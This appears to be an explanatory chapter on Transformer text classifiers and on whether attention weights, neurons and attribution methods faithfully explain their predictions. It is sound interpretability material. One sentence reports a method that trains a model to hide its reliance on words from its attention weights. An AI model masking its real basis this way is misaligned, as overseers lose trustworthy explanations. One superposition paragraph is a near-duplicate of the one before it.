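# Transformer text classifiers and model-agnostic importance methods

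## How a Transformer classifies a text

Text classification assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a mail program sorts messages into spam and not spam, and a shop may sort customer reviews into positive and negative, which is called sentiment analysis. The dominant tool is the Transformer, a kind of neural network that also underlies today's large language models. A Transformer outputs a label and a probability, but it contains no list of the words that led to the label. Methods such as LIME and Shapley values produce such a list without looking inside the model. They change the text, record how the output changes, and give each word a score. Judging those scores requires knowing roughly what the model computes, and it helps to begin with an older classifier whose parameters already give each word a score.

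### Word weights in logistic regression

The older classifier is logistic regression on a "bag of words", meaning a count of each word in the text with the order thrown away. O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, gives its plainest form: one weight for every pairing of a word with a class, and a rule that picks the class with the highest total. With two classes, one weight per word is enough. The classifier multiplies each count x by the weight w of that word, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias:

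z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The total z is the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of the positive class divided by the probability of the negative class. At z = 0 the two classes are equally likely, and above 0 the positive class is more likely. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z into the probability of the positive class.

In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) classify a short film review that criticizes hokeyness and second-rate writing, then praises the cast and the music. They use six features instead of a count for every word. The review has three words from a list of positive words (weight 2.5 each), two from a list of negative words (−5.0 each), the word "no" (−1.2), three first- and second-person pronouns (0.5 each) and no exclamation mark. The sixth feature, with weight 0.7, is the natural logarithm of the number of words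 and punctuation marks, ln(66) = 4.19. With a bias of 0.1, the sum is 7.5 − 10 − 1.2 + 1.5 + 2.93 + 0.1 = 0.83, so the probability of a positive review is 0.70.

That sum also explains the result, since it shows that the negative words lowered the log odds by 10 and the positive words raised them by 7.5. Another negative word would change the log odds by its weight, −5.0, give or take 0.01 for the extra length.

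A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and combinations of words, so it gives "not dull, superb" and "not superb, dull" the same score. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "love" after "don't", where the pair means something that neither word's weight can express. A designer can add a feature for each such combination, but this takes a lot of work, and newer systems learn their features from data instead.

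### From tokens to log odds

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the first Transformer, a machine translation model, in *Attention Is All You Need*. It had an encoder, which turns the input text into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which produces the translation one token at a time. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) kept only the encoder in *BERT*. They first trained it on books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words, mainly by hiding some of the tokens and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. They then fine-tuned it, adjusting all the parameters on labelled examples of one task. Most of the research on explaining text classifiers was developed on models of this type, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026) still call BERT the most widely used bidirectional encoder in *Masked Language Models*.

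Suppose that such a classifier receives the review "The film is dull but the cast is superb".

A tokenizer splits the text into units from a fixed vocabulary, which in BERT has 30,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may be split into several. The tokenizer also puts a special classification token in front of the text. This token has no meaning of its own, but the classifier later predicts the label from the model's output at its position.

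**Embeddings.** The model looks up a learned vector for each token, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller version. It then adds a vector for the token's position and another that marks whether the token is in the first or second sentence, for tasks that take two. The position vector is necessary because the averaging that follows ignores order. In the version of BERT that ignores capitals, the two copies of "the" in the example start with the same token vector and differ only in their position vectors.

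**Attention.** Each layer contains learned matrices that turn every token's vector into three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. To update token i, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It divides each dot product by the square root of the key's length, √d, which keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. A softmax then converts these scores into shares, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

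αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The shares α are the attention weights. Each lies between 0 and 1, and for each token i they add up to 1. For instance, scores of 0, 1.10 and 1.39 have exponentials of about 1, 3 and 4, so the attention weights are 1/8, 3/8 and 4/8. If one score rises and the others stay the same, every other token's weight falls. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the value vectors: sᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.

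BERT-base computes attention twelve times in parallel in every layer. Each of these computations, called a "head", has its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The layer joins the twelve outputs end to end, and one more matrix maps the result to 768 numbers for each token.

**Residual addition.** The layer adds the new vector to the old one and then rescales the sum, a step known as layer normalisation. Part of each token's resulting vector therefore comes directly from the old vector, without passing through that layer's attention average.

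A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. In BERT-base, it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. A second residual addition follows. Because of the nonlinear function, which in the original Transformer sets negative numbers to zero, doubling an input does not generally double its effect.

BERT-base repeats the same sequence of operations in twelve layers, each with its own parameters. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "dull" already contains information from "film", "but" and "superb", and the second layer combines these already mixed vectors. By the last layer, calling it the vector "for" the word "dull" is mostly a convenience. For a text of 20 tokens, the model's 144 attention heads each compute 400 attention weights, or 57,600 in all.

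The classifier uses only the final vector at the classification token. Devlin and colleagues multiply this vector by a matrix with one row of 768 weights per class, which gives each class a score called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the log odds are the difference between the two logits (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024, *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*).

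This last step is a logistic regression like the one above, and anyone with the model file can print its weights. But each weight applies to one of the 768 coordinates of a vector that twelve layers have computed from the whole text, not to an individual word such as "dull" or "superb".

Decoder models, such as GPT and the models behind most chatbots, follow almost the same steps, except that a mask gives every later token an attention weight of zero, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The first token then contains nothing about the rest of the text, so a classifier has to use the last token, the only one that can draw on all the others. One can also leave out the classification layer and ask a language model for a label in words. Jurafsky and Martin, in their chapter on logistic regression, warn that a model prompted this way may be unable to explain why it chose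 the class.

BERT-base has 110 million parameters and the larger BERT has 340 million. ModernBERT-base, a newer open encoder, has 149 million, plus about 676,000 for a classification layer with 111 labels, according to the course slides *ECBS5200 Pre-Work*. Decoders can be far larger. Leemann and colleagues added a classification layer to a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open language model, and trained it on restaurant reviews. They used BERT-sized models for most of their experiments because these were the most popular for text classification on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

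### A toy classifier

A classifier with one layer and one head is small enough to work through by hand, unlike a model with 110 million parameters. It still includes the softmax average, the step that causes most of the problems with word scores.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a model of nearly this kind. The model has one layer, takes its answer from the classification token, and multiplies the attention average by a final row of weights W. With a single head, W can move inside the sum, so W·(Σαⱼvⱼ) = Σαⱼ(W·vⱼ). Each token then has a single value W·vⱼ, positive or negative, in place of a vector. The classification token is the same in every text, so its query q is too, and the unnormalised attention weight exp(q·kⱼ/√d) depends only on token j and its position.

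Once the positions are gone, two fixed numbers describe each token: a weight a, always positive, and a value v. Leaving the classification token itself out of the average, the log odds of the toy classifier are the weighted mean of the token values:

F = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The toy's vocabulary has three words, and the full text contains each of them once.

| Token | Weight a | Value v | Attention weight in the full text | Attention weight × value |
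|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| dull | 3 | −2 | 3/8 | −0.75 |
| superb | 4 | +3 | 4/8 | +1.50 |
| Full text | 8 | | 1 | 0.75 |

The log odds are (0 − 6 + 12)/8 = 6/8 = 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68 that the review is positive.

Even this classifier behaves differently from a bag-of-words model. In a logistic regression, deleting a word with weight 0 changes nothing. Here "The" has the value 0, but deleting it raises the log odds from 0.75 to 6/7, or about 0.86, because "The" receives an eighth of the attention and so dilutes the effect of the other two words. Its contribution is 0 if that means its attention-weighted value, and about −0.11 if it means the change in log odds from including the word.

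The toy is much simpler than a real Transformer. It has no residual addition, no feed-forward step and no further layers to mix the tokens again. But Leemann and colleagues show that in a Transformer with one layer and one head, the tokens affect the log odds only through the starting vector at the classifier's position and the attention average there. They also use a formula of the toy's form as a simple stand-in for trained models.

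### Importance scores and faithfulness

An importance score, or attribution, is a number that a method gives to a word or token for its contribution to one prediction. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) defines the explanation for a text of S tokens as a list of S real numbers, each representing one token's influence on the model's decision. Signed scores are usually positive for words that favour the class in question and negative for words that count against it.

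Such a list is a local explanation, since it concerns a single text. A dataset-level explanation describes the model's behaviour over many texts, for instance by listing the words with the highest average score across ten thousand reviews. In logistic regression the two hardly differ, because a word has the same weight throughout the dataset and its contribution in one text is that weight times its count. In a Transformer they can differ more, because "superb" may strongly affect the prediction for one review and barely affect it for another that calls the film "far from superb".

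Methods also differ in what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. Two examples are LIME and SHAP, which is widely used to estimate Shapley values. Mylonas and colleagues observe that applying them to a Transformer only requires querying it for predictions. A white-box method uses the weights, the activations (the intermediate vectors) or the gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an internal number changes slightly. Explanations designed for one architecture have to be adapted to every new one, which Leemann and colleagues consider a drawback.

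Different importance methods can give different results for the same prediction. Lopardo and colleagues applied seven scoring methods to one prediction of a sentiment classifier. All seven scored the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and a gradient method showed that it counted against a positive label. The two methods based on attention weights, whose use as explanations is disputed, were the only ones to rank "popular" first.

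Rival lists of important words should therefore be judged by something other than how sensible they look. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two. If a classifier has learned to mark a review as negative whenever a certain director's name appears, a list that highlights "dull" would be plausible but wrong. A faithful list would highlight the name, and a reader might well dismiss it as a fault in the method.

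Jacovi and Goldberg consider the confusion dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst case may be that the judge mistakes a persuasive but unfaithful explanation for the real basis of the prediction.

They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, because they would learn that nicer-looking explanations accompany correct answers, but every explanation would be false. They therefore reject users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. They also reject human ratings of the explanations, because people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need one. Finally, they reject tests that compare the scores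 with words marked by human annotators, because those words show what a person thinks the model ought to use, and an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

It is harder to say what should replace human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, only tests that rest on often unstated assumptions. One assumption is that the parts of a text contribute independently. Heat maps, which colour each word by its score, depend on this assumption, but Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse it. The toy classifier violates it, since the effect of "dull" depends on how much weight the other words have.

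They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input where the two don't match. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews, for example, but not for question answering.

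## Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights look more like importance scores than any other numbers inside a Transformer. Each token has a weight, and because the weights are proportions that sum to 1, a program can show them directly as a heat map. They also require no extra computation, since the model already computes them to make its prediction.

People read attention weights as explanations before the Transformer existed. The first translation models with attention had a single attention layer. Attention's inventors plotted which source words each translated word drew on, and the plots often matched words with their translations, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) recount in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. Text classifiers of the time had a similar design. A recurrent network, usually a long short-term memory network (LSTM), read the text word by word in both directions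 and produced a vector for each position. One attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a label. If "waste" had the largest weight in a negative film review, it was natural to conclude that the word had caused the label.

### Correlations and altered weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different outputs. They trained models on seven two-class tasks, including classifying film reviews, news topics and hospital discharge notes, and on question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their analysis concerns bidirectional LSTMs.

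For the first prediction, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score (the change in output after deleting the word). They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On the two-class tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.07 to 0.49, and between attention and leave-one-out scores from 0.06 to 0.47. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average.

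The agreement depended heavily on the encoder below the attention layer. With an encoder that processes each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to 0.60–0.79 on the same tasks. An LSTM's vector at the position of "waste" also contains information from surrounding words, so a large weight on that vector is not necessarily a large weight on the word. The same reasoning applies to the upper layers of a Transformer.

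To test the second prediction, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights and held the rest of the model fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times. For many texts the output barely changed, even when one word had held most of the attention. Then they searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts they found weights that differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the adversarial ones favoured "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. The main exception was the positive class in the diabetes task, where changing the weights changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telltale words decide those cases.

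In the toy classifier, for example, the log odds would stay at 0.75 if the attention weights for "The", "dull" and "superb" were 3/4, 0 and 1/4, since a quarter of the +3 for "superb" is 0.75. A heat map of these weights would highlight "The" and leave "dull" blank.

Jain and Wallace admit that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not ground truth, and that an attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

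### Erasing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim. They checked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer, not the original words. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating, with five or ten classes. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final layer.

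In the models whose last attention layer covers whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the label for 9% of the Yahoo texts, 14% of the IMDB texts and about 10% of the Amazon and Yelp texts. Erasing another sentence at random changed it for only 2% to 5%. Attention is therefore better than chance at finding influential sentences. But in at least 85% of the texts, the label stayed the same without the top sentence, even though these models typically have ten or fewer sentences to average. This may be partly because sentences repeat the same evidence, as when several sentences of a question about sport each reveal the topic.

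Serrano and Smith then erased items one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the label changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight. Attention often did better than the random order but clearly worse than the gradient. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the number of texts where the gradient order changed the label sooner was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did.

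Many of the recurrent models that attend to single words kept their label until a large part of the text was removed, so the explanation was too long to be useful. In models without an encoder, labels changed much sooner, and attention generally did at least as well as the gradient. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many positions. Together with Jain and Wallace's result for separately encoded words, this is good evidence that mixing information across positions is a large part of the problem. Serrano and Smith did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, the two features that define the Transformer.

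### Adversaries trained as whole models

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but criticized the altered weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed a separate set of weights for each text, independently of the parameters that normally compute them, which does not show that any single model could produce all of these weights.

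This objection also holds for the toy classifier. It would need unnormalised weights of about 3, 0 and 1, instead of 1, 3 and 4, to produce attention weights of 3/4, 0 and 1/4. The altered weights reproduce the output for one text, but they change the log odds for "The dull" from −1.5 to about 0.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete adversarial models. The training rewarded a model for matching the original model's predictions and for producing attention weights far from the original ones:

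loss = TVD(predictions) − λ · KL(attention weights)

TVD is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of weights departs from another, and λ sets the balance between matching the predictions and changing the attention. The adversaries succeeded on all four datasets kept for this test. Their attention differed from the original by at least 0.4 on a scale that ends at 0.69, yet the predictions changed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average and accuracy remained about the same. Still, for the same difference in attention, the adversaries imitated the original predictions less accurately than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

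Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. Giving every position the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes notes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped the two news datasets because altering a model's attention is a poor test if the model works equally well without learned attention. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points as a baseline for how much attention varies between runs. It hardly varied on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film-review sentences, but it varied a great deal for the negative diabetes cases, so large adversarial differences are less remarkable there.

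In their last test, they imposed fixed attention weights on a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights contain information about which words matter, the simple model should perform better with them. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
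| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, while the adversarial ones did harm on two and helped far less on diabetes. On anemia, the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original. Ordinary training therefore produces attention weights that are far from arbitrary. The test shows that these weights identify words useful for the task, even to another model, but it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words for a particular prediction. The trained adversaries are evidence against attention's faithfulness in this sense, because they make nearly the same predictions with different heat maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should concern anyone looking for the one true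 explanation. They defend attention as one explanation among several, which may be enough for a user who wants a plausible account.

Attention weights can also be deliberately misleading. Bastings and Filippova describe a 2020 method by Pruthi and colleagues that trains a model to put little attention on specified words even though it demonstrably relies on them for its predictions.

### Many heads, no signs

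The models in this dispute had one attention weight per word, or per sentence, just before the output. BERT-base has 144 heads, each with a full table of weights, so anyone who wants one score per token must decide how to combine them. Mylonas and colleagues collected the options. One can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, and do the same with the layers. The resulting table has a row and a column for each token, and one can reduce it to a list of token scores in four ways, such as taking the row of the classification token. With H heads per layer and M layers, this gives (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 possible explanations, or 784 for BERT-base.

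Their study of which combination works best was inconclusive, so they wrote a program that computes every combination of the attention weights for each text and keeps the one with the highest faithfulness score. To calculate this score from the model's inputs and outputs, the program deletes each token in turn and checks whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.

A softmax never produces a negative number, so attention weights cannot show whether a token is evidence for or against a class. Mylonas and colleagues also tried the scores before the softmax, which can be negative, but a negative score means only that the query and key match poorly and the token will receive little weight. The word "dull" can have a high positive score and still lower the log odds.

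A third difficulty is that attention weights leave out the value vectors. If the toy classifier's unnormalised weight for "The" rises from 1 to 8 and everything else stays the same, "The" takes 8/15, or 53%, of the attention, and the log odds of the full text fall to 6/15 = 0.40.

| Token | Weight a | Attention weight | Value v | Log odds without the token | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 8 | 53% | 0 | 0.86 | +0.46 |
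| dull | 3 | 20% | −2 | 1.00 | +0.60 |
| superb | 4 | 27% | +3 | −0.55 | −0.95 |

"The" has twice the attention of "superb", yet removing it changes the output less than removing either of the other words. In this classifier, the effect of removing a token follows an exact rule:

change = attention weight × (log odds of the remaining text − value of the token)

A token with a large attention weight has a large effect only if its value differs from what the rest of the text already gives. If the two are equal, the token has no effect, however high its weight.

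In a full Transformer, the value is a vector, and attention is followed by a residual addition and a feed-forward network. Later layers can amplify, ignore or cancel what a head adds. Lopardo and colleagues cite two theoretical studies showing that a single attention pattern may reveal little. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that in Transformers that process strings of nested brackets, one layer's attention pattern can be almost random while accuracy stays high. Li and colleagues (2023) showed that a Transformer learning the topics of texts can come close to the best possible loss with uniform attention, because other parts of the model compensate.

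### Rollout, flow and other repairs

Several methods are designed to correct attention weights rather than replace them. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced two that account for how information from different tokens mixes across layers. Both represent the model as a graph with one node per token in each layer. Edges weighted by attention connect each layer to the next, and extra edges represent the residual connections.

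**Attention rollout** multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to the output position and adds up the products over all paths. In the usual version, which *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies to images, half of each token's new vector comes from its own old vector and half from the average attention of the heads:

Â = 0.5 · (average attention) + 0.5 · I

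Here I is the identity matrix, which connects each token only to itself. The method computes Â for every layer and multiplies the matrices together. Suppose "dull" gives 0.6 of its attention to "not" in the first layer, and the classification token gives 0.8 of its attention to "dull" in the second. After these weights are halved, the path from "not" through "dull" to the classification token contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the score of "not".

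**Attention flow** uses the same network but treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from the output position to each input token. The narrowest connection limits the flow along a single path, so the path in the example could carry 0.3. Flow takes far more computation than rollout. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work for rollout and multiplies the upper bound on the work for flow by sixteen. Flow has one theoretical advantage. Lopardo and colleagues report a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) that, at least within a layer, attention flows are Shapley values, while raw attention weights are not.

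The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) reports that rollout and flow agree better with gradient-based importance scores than raw attention does. It also notes that rollout assumes layers combine token identities linearly according to the attention weights. This omits the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. In the toy example, which has one layer and no residual addition, rollout would simply return 53% for "The". Rollout also does not depend on the class, so it gives the same list for "positive" as for "negative". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout only as a description of how attention passes information on, not of how the hidden states (the vectors between the layers) change.

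**Norm-based analysis** accounts for the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measure the length of the vector that a token contributes after weighting. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists their work among the corrections to raw attention. In the modified toy example, this length is the attention weight times the size of the value, which gives 0 for "The", 0.4 for "dull" and 0.8 for "superb". The tokens now rank in the same order as the effects of removing them. But a length has no sign, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the final layer's output.

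**Effective attention**, by Brunner and colleagues (2020), removes the part of the attention weights that has no influence on the head's output. If a text has more tokens than the value vectors have entries (64 in BERT-base), some changes to the weights leave that output exactly the same. In the modified toy, where each value is a single number, effective attention gives scores of 0 for "The", −0.06 for "dull" and +0.09 for "superb". These scores don't add up to 1, and they are proportional to the token values whatever the original weights were. Both norm-based and effective attention give "The" a score of 0, although removing it raises the log odds by 0.46.

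### Attention in decoder models

The repairs were designed for encoders such as BERT. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on generative decoder models and compared it with its own method, which manipulates attention and records how the output changes. On SQuAD, a question-answering dataset with marked answers, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for AtMan. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two positions, possibly because of the decoder's mask. The comparison favours the paper's own method, and the researchers had to adapt rollout for decoders, but the gap is wide. They did not evaluate attention flow because it required too much computation for large language models.

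More recently, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that sometimes uses a word after being instructed not to. If attention explained these failures, one would expect the model to attend less to "Do not" or more to the forbidden word when it fails. Under the conditions where most failures occurred, "Do not" received 0.006 of the attention in both failures and successes, while the forbidden word received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behave differently, but they are what a user would normally see, and they do not distinguish failures from successes. The paper treats attention as a signal of where information is routed, not of whether the model uses it.

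### Attention or saliency

Bastings and Filippova questioned efforts to defend attention as an explanation. They observed that most work on the subject aims to tell a model developer which input tokens mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose, and score the inputs by using gradients, passing relevance backwards through the layers or erasing words. They typically follow the computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes an intermediate point, where the vectors may already mix information from several tokens. Researchers also test attention by comparing it with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why they don't use the gradients directly. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

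Their argument is persuasive for that goal and that user, but it does not establish that saliency scores are right. They acknowledge that erasing words can produce text unlike anything the model has seen, and that a list of token scores explains a deep model only in a narrow sense. Agreement between methods does not establish that the scores are right either. *Order in the Court* compared explanation methods on a recurrent model and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. According to Lopardo and colleagues, it concluded that agreement should not serve as a criterion unless a ground truth is available. This weakens Jain and Wallace's correlation test, but not their finding that predictions can stay the same when attention weights change.

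Attention weights are still used as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which statutes apply to a court case and explains its choice by the attention weights of the sentences. The paper cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention as explanation, then tests the explanations by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking how the prediction changes. The evidence for the explanations therefore comes from removing sentences, which does not require attention weights.

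In 2022, Bibal and colleagues reviewed the dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions and, as Lopardo and colleagues report, concluded that the answer depends heavily on the task. Studies of BERT and GPT-2 found that attention gives reliable information about syntax, such as parts of speech, with grammatical knowledge spread over various heads and layers. These findings describe what a model does across many sentences but do not explain why it labelled a single review as negative.

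Tasks with two texts, such as translation, also depend more on attention than single-text classification does. Bastings and Filippova note that uniform weights substantially damage a translation model, while random weights have a minimal effect on text classification. Results from classifiers may therefore not carry over to translation. But even in translation, the task for which attention was invented, Ding and colleagues (2019) got better word alignments from saliency methods than from attention weights.

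## Hidden states, neurons, circuits and gradients

For a text of 20 tokens, BERT-base computes about 184,000 numbers in the token vectors that its layers output and another 737,000 inside its feed-forward networks, in addition to its attention weights. Anyone with the model file can print all of these numbers, but interpreting them is difficult. Researchers encountered several separate obstacles before they had methods that give even partial answers.

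### Token vectors mix with depth

One idea is to follow a single word, say "dull", through the layers and see how its vector changes. This only works if the vector still represents that word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether it does in pre-trained BERT-base, without fine-tuning, using 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset that averaged 58 tokens each.

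They first checked whether a token can be recovered from its later vectors. For each layer, they trained a linear map to predict a token's starting vector from its vector at that layer, then picked the nearest starting vector in the same text. This identified 93% of the tokens even after the last layer. But the way BERT encodes a token's identity changes across layers, since a map trained on the first layer identified fewer than 70% of the tokens at layers 11 and 12.

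They then measured how much of each vector comes from the token at its own position:

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here xᵢ is the starting vector of token i and eⱼ is the vector at position j after a given layer. The derivative measures how strongly a small change in xᵢ changes eⱼ, and the division turns these sensitivities into shares that add up to 1. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, a token always contributed more to that vector than any other token did, but in the last two layers another token contributed more in 30% of cases.

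The two results are compatible. A share of 10.7% is small, but it is about six times what each token would have if 58 tokens shared equally, which may be enough to keep the word recognisable. Recovering "dull" from a vector shows which word is at that position, but not how combining it with "but the cast is superb" has changed its representation. Most of the mixing was between neighbouring words, but Brunner and colleagues list the classification token as an exception, and the classifier uses only that token's vector.

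### One neuron, several meanings

If each of the 768 coordinates of the classification token's vector stood for a concept, such as praise for the acting, the classifier's final weights would explain a label almost as clearly as word weights do. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined these coordinates, which they call neurons, in BERT-base without fine-tuning. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and read the ten sentences from each dataset that gave a neuron its highest values.

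Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret in each of three datasets. The Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. The top passages from a question-answering dataset described events and began with a date. In the top sentences from a collection of novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 coordinates. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

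Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the data and partly to BERT, and they also suspect annotator error. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, and sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Some directions have a more general meaning. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs tested, but only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the question-answering passages. A meaning that holds within film reviews might be enough for a classifier that only receives film reviews, but it could fail without warning on forum posts or news articles.

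### More features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for why some neurons respond to unrelated things. They assume that a network represents each feature (roughly, a property of the input) as a direction in its vector space. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if some interference between them is acceptable. They call this superposition.

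"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. In one experiment, a small network was trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

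Features in the pentagon interfere with one another. If every direction has length 1, a feature with the value 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes the −0.81, and subtracting a constant removes the 0.31. This works well as long as only one feature is present at a time, so superposition is useful when features are rare. But neither coordinate corresponds to a feature any more.

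When there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes such a network as a compressed version of a larger one in which each neuron has a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues are more cautious, writing that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real ones.

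They also argue that for some vectors, such as those passed between a Transformer's layers, the coordinates have no special status. One could rotate all the vectors and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would produce the same outputs from different coordinates. This may be why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons in the BERT study.

### Equal accuracy, different internals

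Even a correct account of one trained model may not hold for another with the same accuracy. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this with Dyck languages, which are sets of strings with correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The task suits this question because it has a textbook solution, which is to keep a stack of the open brackets and match each closing bracket with the one on top. One might expect a model that worked this way to attend to the last unmatched open bracket.

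Wen and colleagues trained Transformers with two layers and one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, and all the models reached at least 97% accuracy at predicting the closing bracket. Most did not have the stack-like attention pattern. To measure how much the patterns varied, they trained each architecture from 40 random starting points and computed the squared difference between the attention tables for one string. The average was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random tables. It fell to 0.24 when they forced the first layer to output only the type and depth of each bracket, so the design of a model can narrow the range of solutions.

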